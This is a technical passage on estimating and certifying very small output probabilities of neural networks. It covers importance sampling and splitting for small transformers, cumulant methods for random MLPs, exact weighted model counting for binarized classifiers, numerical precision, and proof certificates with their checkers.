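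Parulekar and Liu add a method that applies multilevel splitting to the model's last internal vector instead of its input. They fit a heavy-tailed distribution to the vectors that ordinary inputs produce, then move through this space towards vectors that yield the target token. When the loss penalized over- and underestimates about equally, this method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates much more heavily, QLD did better. An auditor who is more concerned about underestimates may therefore prefer QLD, but its tendency to overestimate was observed on this benchmark and is not guaranteed for another token.

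The reference values are uncertain. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 2³² samples, so its estimated probability has a relative standard error of 48%. Parulekar and Liu find that this error is small compared with how much the estimators' errors vary from token to token. But the benchmark cannot go much below 10⁻⁹, because nobody can check the answers there by sampling.

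### Why these estimates are not sound bounds

None of these methods gives a guaranteed upper bound for a trained language model. Importance sampling can miss triggering inputs. QLD depends on an independence assumption that Wu and Hilton found inaccurate, since its results stopped improving with more samples while still worse than importance sampling's. Splitting on internal vectors computes a probability under the fitted distribution, and some of the vectors it visits may not correspond to any token sequence. Parulekar and Liu state that their estimates are not certified bounds.

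If a search finds a triggering input, the known probability of that input is a sound lower bound, but this bound will usually be tiny. The best upper bound for these small transformers comes from plain sampling. If a token never appears in 2^32 samples, its probability is at most 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ with 95% confidence.

An exact method would first need an exact encoding of the model. Linear inequalities cannot encode these transformers exactly because their activation functions are curved. A bit-by-bit encoding would have to cover about 25 million weights (512 × 48,262) in the output layer alone, whereas the largest binarized networks in the counting experiments by Baluta and colleagues had 51,410 parameters.

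Wu and Hilton still want methods that don't search for inputs, and they give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function built so that nobody can find an input with a chosen output. Importance sampling would fail completely on this model, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate of the chosen output's probability. The open problem is to make such reasoning about a network's internals reliable.

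Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, make progress for fully connected networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs. Their algorithm passes a description of the whole distribution through the network, layer by layer, without sampling. The description consists of cumulants, which are the means, the covariances and higher-order terms. The higher-order terms are zero for a Gaussian and measure how far a distribution departs from one.

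The higher-order terms matter greatly in the tails. A variable with mean 0, variance 1 and a third cumulant of 0.1 is slightly skewed. For this variable, the standard first correction to the Gaussian formula raises the probability of exceeding 3 by 44%, from 0.00135 to 0.00194. It multiplies the probability of exceeding 6 by 4.6. There the correction is larger than the Gaussian estimate itself, which is a sign that the calculation needs further terms.

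The rare-event test used networks with width 256 and four hidden layers, and estimated the probability that a value in the last hidden layer exceeds 3. The algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. Its relative error was under 30% for probabilities around 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are a hundred times too small for that many samples to detect. It outperformed all the alternatives for probabilities down to nearly 10⁻⁸.

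Wu and colleagues also prove that a version of their method beats sampling by a factor equal to the network's width, if the width is large enough and the activation functions are polynomials. The proof bounds the average squared error over random choices of weights, so an individual network could have a large error. Training also makes the weights far from random, and Wu and colleagues say their guarantees don't extend to trained networks.

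### Does the input distribution matter more than the arithmetic?

Even an exactly computed probability of 10⁻⁹ might mean little, because small errors in the weights of many inputs multiply, as in the earlier example with 256 pixels. If the neuron's 100 inputs are each on with probability 0.51 instead of 0.50, its firing probability rises sixfold, from 6.3 × 10⁻²³ to 3.7 × 10⁻²². Dependence between inputs can matter far more. If a fault turns on all 100 inputs in one case in a million, the neuron fires with probability at least 10⁻⁶, more than 10¹⁶ times the original answer. A dataset with 100,000 records would probably contain no trace of the fault.

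The objection is weakest when people specify the distribution themselves, because the distribution is then part of the problem statement rather than an estimate from data. Wu and colleagues mention board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments, and deliberately added random noise is another example.

Once there is a circuit, an analyst can also quickly compute the probability for a range of distributions. If each of the neuron's inputs is on with probability 0.7, the neuron fires with probability 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰. Turning inputs on never stops the neuron firing, so this is an upper bound for all distributions in which the inputs are independent and each is on with probability at most 0.7. A claim that the probability is below 10⁻⁹ therefore holds despite large errors in the individual frequencies, so an exact value far below the required threshold is useful even if its leading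 digits are unreliable. The fault that turns on all inputs would still make the claim false.

Wu and Hilton suggest using tail probabilities differently, to find out whether a model would ever behave catastrophically after deployment. One could choose a distribution that gives every possible input some probability, then estimate how likely catastrophic behaviour is under it. The definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model couldn't meet it by accident.

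The relevant probabilities are so small that even a very low bound can leave many dangerous inputs. If the distribution consists of 30 tokens chosen uniformly from a vocabulary of 48,262, each sequence has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴¹. A bound of 10⁻⁹ would allow more than 10¹³¹ dangerous sequences, and an attacker needs only one. Webb and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own method, since the distance to the nearest failure may matter more against an effective adversary than how common failures are. Ruling out every dangerous input would require proving that the probability is exactly zero, which is ordinary verification and, as shown above, NP-hard in general.

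## Checking a result that claims to be exact

A probability reported as exact can be wrong because of an error in the formula, the arithmetic or the counting program. A reviewer should check them in that order, because correct counting doesn't help if the formula describes the wrong network.

### Does the formula describe the deployed classifier?

Analysts often change a network before encoding it. Shi and colleagues, for example, trained their digit networks with sigmoid activations and compiled versions with step functions. Suppose two hidden neurons each output 0.6, and the output neuron fires when their sum reaches 1.5. With sigmoids the sum is 1.2, so the output neuron doesn't fire. Step functions turn both outputs into 1, which raises the sum to 2, so the output neuron fires. The two networks are most likely to disagree on inputs that leave hidden neurons close to 0.5. The analyst should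 deploy the step network or measure how often the two networks disagree.

Truncating a neuron's weights and threshold changes no decision if every weighted sum is farther from the threshold than truncation can shift the comparison. For the neuron 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52, the closest sum is 0.10, which is 0.42 from the threshold. Keeping one decimal gives weights of 1.1, 0.9 and −1.0 and a threshold of 0.5. This shifts the comparison by at most 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.17, so no decision can change. Dropping all decimals can shift it by up to 1.67, which is more than 0.42, so this argument no longer applies, and the probability changes from 0.202 to 0.730.

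The formula assumes real arithmetic, but deployed programs usually use floating-point numbers and round after every operation. Take a neuron that fires when 0.7A + 0.1B + 0.2C ≥ 1. In real arithmetic it fires only when all three inputs are 1, which has probability 0.006 under the usual weights. In standard double precision, (0.7 + 0.1) + 0.2 gives 1, but (0.7 + 0.2) + 0.1 gives 0.9999999999999999. A program that adds the terms in the second order never fires this neuron, so two devices with the same weights can make different decisions.

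For networks with step activations, the analyst can use the counter to bound the effect of truncation and rounding. Let e be the most that these errors can shift any neuron's sum relative to its threshold. If every sum in the encoded network is further than e from its threshold, every neuron in the deployed network gives the same output, layer by layer. The probability that the networks disagree is therefore at most the probability that some sum lies within e of its threshold. This condition can also be written as a formula, so the counter can compute its probability. In the example above, only the input with all three values equal to 1 produces a sum that close, so the two probabilities differ by at most 0.006.

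Yang and colleagues mention the absence of floating-point arithmetic as an advantage of binarized networks. This advantage is lost if the deployed program still runs batch normalization in floating point. But a binarized neuron with n inputs has only n + 1 possible sums, so a reviewer can run the normalization code on all of them and check that each decision matches the threshold in the formula. An exhaustive check of 200 neurons with 784 inputs each takes 157,000 evaluations.

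### Comparing the formula and the network on many inputs

A direct test also covers preprocessing and the final choice of class:

1. Run the deployed program on an input, including its preprocessing.
2. Fix the formula's input variables to the same values, and let a SAT solver find the output.
3. Compare the two labels.
4. Exclude the solution found and search again. If every auxiliary variable has a full definition, a second solution for the same input reveals double counting.

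The inputs should include random draws from the input distribution, real examples, and cases with tied or nearly tied scores. Inverted colours or a wrong pixel order will usually cause many disagreements. A wrong tie-breaking rule affects only tied inputs, which random draws may miss.

If N random inputs produce no disagreement, the probability of a disagreement is at most about 3/N with 95% confidence. With a million inputs, this bound places the deployed network's probability within 0.000003 of the computed one. That is precise enough to check a result of 0.202 but not one of 10⁻⁹, because disagreements could be 3,000 times as common as the event.

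For a rare event, the reviewer can use the compiled circuit to draw N inputs on which the event should occur, each with probability proportional to its weight. If the event occurs on all N in the deployed network, its probability there is at least (1 − 3/N) times the computed value, again with 95% confidence. This test can't find inputs that cause the event only in the deployed network. To rule those out, the reviewer needs an argument about every neuron, like the two above.

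### Rounding, overflow and underflow

A model counter can use an exact search algorithm and still print a rounded number. Bryant (2025), in *Numerical Considerations in Weighted Model Counting*, notes that the 2020 weighted counting competition accepted answers within 10% of the reference value. More recent competitions have required 0.1%.

Double precision stores 53 significant bits, so each operation has a relative rounding error of at most about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. When all weights are nonnegative, these errors grow slowly. Multiplying two numbers roughly adds their relative errors, while adding two numbers gives at most the larger of their relative errors. Each operation also adds its own rounding error. The inputs of an AND gate share no variables, so the total error depends on the number of variables, not on the number of gates.

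Bryant proves this for decision-DNNFs, the kind of d-DNNF that most top-down compilers produce, in which every OR gate branches on one variable. For n variables, the number of correct significant digits in double precision is at least

15.95 − log₁₀ n − c,

where c is 0.60, or 0.85 if the program rescales the weights so that each variable's two weights add up to 1. The largest formula in the experiments by Baluta and colleagues had about 3.5 million variables, which gives at least 8.5 correct digits. The bound concerns relative error, so a probability of 10⁻²³ is as accurate as one of 0.2. For SDDs and general d-DNNFs there is no such simple formula, but a program can compute an error bound gate by gate before the evaluation.

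The bound also assumes that every intermediate value fits into the number format. Doubles range from about 10⁻³⁰⁸ to 10³⁰⁸, and classifier queries can easily leave this range:

- The number of black-and-white images of 32 by 32 pixels, 2^1024, is just too large for a double.
- If each of an image's 784 pixel values has probability 0.3, the image has probability 10⁻⁴¹⁰, which a double stores as zero.
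- Auxiliary variables have weights 1 and 1, which rescaling turns into 1/2 and 1/2. With 1,100 of them, the circuit's output is 2^1100 times too small and becomes zero. The correction factor of 2^1100 becomes infinity, and the program multiplies zero by infinity. One neuron with 784 inputs already needs about 1,600 variables in the compact adder encoding.

Bryant evaluated 100 compiled competition formulas with their original weights in double precision. Five overflowed and 40 underflowed. An infinity or an undefined result is easy to notice, but a zero can be mistaken for a finding that the event is impossible. If the weights are positive, a SAT solver can show that the zero is wrong by finding a single model. To avoid these failures, Bryant uses an extended-range double, which stores a separate 64-bit exponent beside an ordinary double. It took 7% longer and completed all 1,000 test runs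 with nonnegative random weights, of which 628 had failed in ordinary double precision.

### Subtraction and negative weights

Subtracting two nearly equal numbers can leave no correct digits in the result, which is called cancellation. If a program computes the probability of a rare output as 1 minus the total probability of all other outputs, a true value of 6.3 × 10⁻²³ becomes zero, because double-precision numbers just below 1 are about 10⁻¹⁶ apart. The program should therefore count the rare output directly.

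Negative weights introduce subtraction into the count. For example, the difference between the probabilities of two classifiers f and g can be computed in one pass by adding a variable Z with w(Z) = 1 and w(¬Z) = −1, and counting (Z ∧ f) ∨ (¬Z ∧ g). For the small neuron and A ∨ B, the result is 0.202 − 0.28 = −0.078. But if both probabilities are near 0.2 and differ by 10⁻²⁰, double precision returns zero or rounding noise, possibly with the wrong sign. Bryant constructs a family of formulas with a single negative weight that needs about 60 more bits of precision for each additional variable, so no fixed precision is enough for the whole family.

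Interval arithmetic shows the loss of precision. It stores a lower and an upper bound for every gate, rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up. With two significant digits, the neuron's probability becomes the interval from 0.19 to 0.21. Subtracting 0.20 gives an interval from −0.01 to 0.01, so the reviewer can see that the calculation hasn't determined the sign of the true difference, which is 0.002.

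| Arithmetic | Guarantee | Bryant's measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Extended-range double | error bound, nonnegative weights only | 2.0 s on average |
| 128-bit floating point | 30 digits for up to 10 million variables, nonnegative weights only | 7.3 s on average |
| 128-bit intervals | encloses the true value for any weights | confirmed 30 digits in 81% of runs with mixed signs |
| Rational numbers | exact | 107 s on average for nonnegative runs that finished |

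Rational arithmetic stores every number as a fraction of whole numbers, which can become enormous. In one of Bryant's examples, the last addition needed 1.87 gigabytes. Over 2,500 runs, rational arithmetic took 95.2 hours and ran out of memory 50 times. A combined method used floating point for nonnegative weights, interval arithmetic for weights of mixed sign, and fractions only when the intervals were too wide. It finished all the runs in 13.1 hours total and guaranteed at least 30 digits of precision. Most classifier queries need far less precision, since people rarely know the input probabilities to even five digits.

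### Quick tests of the counter

A simple test of the solver is to count the assignments in each class separately and check that the unweighted counts add up to exactly 2^n for n binary inputs. The neuron outputs 1 for four assignments of A, B and C and 0 for the other four, so the total should be 8. If a faulty counter misses the assignment A = B = C = 1, the total is 7. The test doesn't catch errors that move an assignment from one class to another, because the total stays the same.

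Comparing the circuits from two compilers can also reveal errors. *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting* (Bryant, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2025) describes function hashing, which evaluates both circuits with the same random weights in a finite field, such as the whole numbers modulo a prime. This arithmetic has no rounding, so different results prove that the circuits compute different functions. For example, with weights 3, 5 and 2 for A, B and C modulo 11, the neuron's circuit gives 4, but a faulty circuit without the branch for A = B = C = 1 gives 7. With 784 inputs and the prime 2^61 − 1, two different functions give the same result with probability below 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. Agreement is therefore strong evidence that the circuits are equivalent, though both compilers could have made the same mistake.

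### What a certificate proves

A certificate removes the need to trust the compiler. Bryant and colleagues write the compiled circuit into a file together with a proof that it is equivalent to the CNF. For the neuron, the CNF is (A ∨ B) ∧ (A ∨ ¬C) ∧ (B ∨ ¬C), and the circuit has five gates:

- m = ¬A ∧ B
- s = A ∨ m
- u = ¬C ∧ s
- t = C ∧ A ∧ B
- r = u ∨ t, the output

The checker first confirms that the circuit is decomposable and deterministic. It then confirms that the circuit implies every clause, so the count includes no input that violates the formula. If the clause A ∨ B is false, then A and B are both false, which makes m, s, u, t and finally r false. The checker confirms the other two clauses in the same way.

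Finally, the checker confirms that the formula implies the circuit, so that no model is missing. The proof has two steps:

1. C ∨ r holds. Suppose C and r are both false. Then u is false, so s is false, so A and m are false. The clause A ∨ B now forces B to be true, which makes m true, a contradiction.
2. r holds. Suppose r is false. Step 1 makes C true, and the clauses then make A and B true. This makes t true, and therefore r, a contradiction.

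To check each step, the checker only follows forced values until they conflict. The certificate lists which clauses to use, so the checker doesn't have to search and can be small. Bryant and colleagues wrote one in Lean 4, a language for writing programs and proving theorems about them. They proved that if the checker accepts a certificate, the circuit is equivalent to the formula. They also proved that their evaluation of the circuit gives the correct weighted or unweighted count.

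A circuit that lacks the branch t passes every check except the last one, so its probability, 0.196, is a certified lower bound on the true value of 0.202. If the weights are nonnegative, a certificate without its last part still proves a lower bound. Bryant and colleagues could produce only such one-sided proofs for seven of their benchmark problems.

Some proof rules from ordinary SAT solving are unsafe for counting because they preserve only whether a formula has a model, not how many it has. For example, one standard rule permits adding the clause x2 ∨ ¬x3 to the formula x1 ∨ x3, which reduces the number of models from six to four. Bryant and colleagues showed that an earlier certification system for the compiler D4 could accept an incorrect circuit because the checker it relied on permitted this rule. Disabling the rule fixed the problem.

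### The cost of certificates and errors in the checkers

The benchmark consisted of 180 formulas from the 2022 Model Counting Competition. D4 compiled 123 of them within 4,000 seconds each, and Bryant and colleagues fully checked 111 of these. Producing and checking the proof took a median of 12.5 times as long as compilation, and up to 177 times as long. These runs used an unverified checker written in C. The Lean checker was typically about 3.5 times slower. These figures are not specific to encoded classifiers, for which the overhead could be different.

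Fichte and Szeider (2026), in *count-catcher*, found that the fast checker reported a wrong count for 7 of 91 certificates. In one case it reported 8,281,581,627,129,036,755 models instead of 8,281,581,627,129,350,099. The first 13 digits agree, so no plausibility check would have caught the error. The proof was valid, but the program sometimes discarded a remainder when simplifying fractions. The verified checker was right in all 91 cases, though it depended on two unproved lemmas, which Fichte and Szeider proved without changing the program. Bryant and colleagues had run D4 thousands of times and never found a wrong result, so in this evidence the known arithmetic error was in a checker, not the compiler.

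Fichte and Szeider's tool turns a certificate into a Lean theorem about the number of models. It proved theorems for 96 of the same 180 formulas, and its checks took about a quarter as long as those of the verified checker. Almost all the failures occurred before checking began, during compilation or proof generation. The tool doesn't yet support weights, but an analyst could use the chain formulas from the section on direct counting, which turn a weighted count into an unweighted one by adding variables.

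Certified approximate counting also exists for binarized networks. For ordinary networks, Yang and colleagues noted in 2025 that no fully verified proof checker existed and that verification tools had repeatedly given wrong answers in the annual competitions. A reviewer given bounds that such a tool reports as sound should therefore ask for a second tool's result, or at least a comparison with random samples.

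### What a certificate leaves open

The proof starts from the CNF, so a certificate can be valid even if the formula is wrong. The proof also doesn't cover the weights, so it still passes if someone swaps the weights of two pixels. The reviewer must also trust Lean and its compiler, and confirm that the checker read the intended file. Bryant and colleagues' checker can print the formula it read so the reviewer can compare it with the original.

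The unweighted count also depends on the number of variables, because each variable that occurs in no clause doubles it. The digit networks by Shi and colleagues can depend on at most 169 of their 256 pixels. If an encoder leaves out the other 87 and the analyst still divides the count by 2²⁵⁶, the probability is too small by a factor of 2⁸⁷, or about 10²⁶.

Fichte and Szeider verify that a formula means what it should with an encoding lemma, a proof that the formula's models correspond one to one to the objects of interest. Their objects are mathematical, such as Latin squares, grids in which every symbol occurs once in each row and column. The Latin square encoder and its proofs took 983 lines of Lean. Some of their encoders and lemmas work for every graph, so a new graph needs no new proof. A lemma for binarized networks could similarly cover every network the encoder accepts. It would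 have to account for the auxiliary variables, which their encoders avoid, and the reviewer would still have to compare the network in the theorem with the deployed program.

### What to report

A reader can check an exact result only if the report states:

- The classifier version, including the weights file, the inference program, its number format and any changes made before encoding.
- The input distribution, with all weights, their source and any dependence between inputs.
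- The event and any condition on the inputs, including how the classifier breaks ties.
- The encoding, with the formula file, the list of input variables, the treatment of auxiliary variables and the results of the comparison with the deployed program.
- The solver, with its version and settings, and the certificate and checker if there are any.
- The arithmetic, with the number of guaranteed digits and whether any weights were negative.
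- The kind of guarantee: an exact value, sound bounds, an (ε, δ) guarantee or a statistical confidence level.
- The runs that timed out or ran out of memory, with the limits used.
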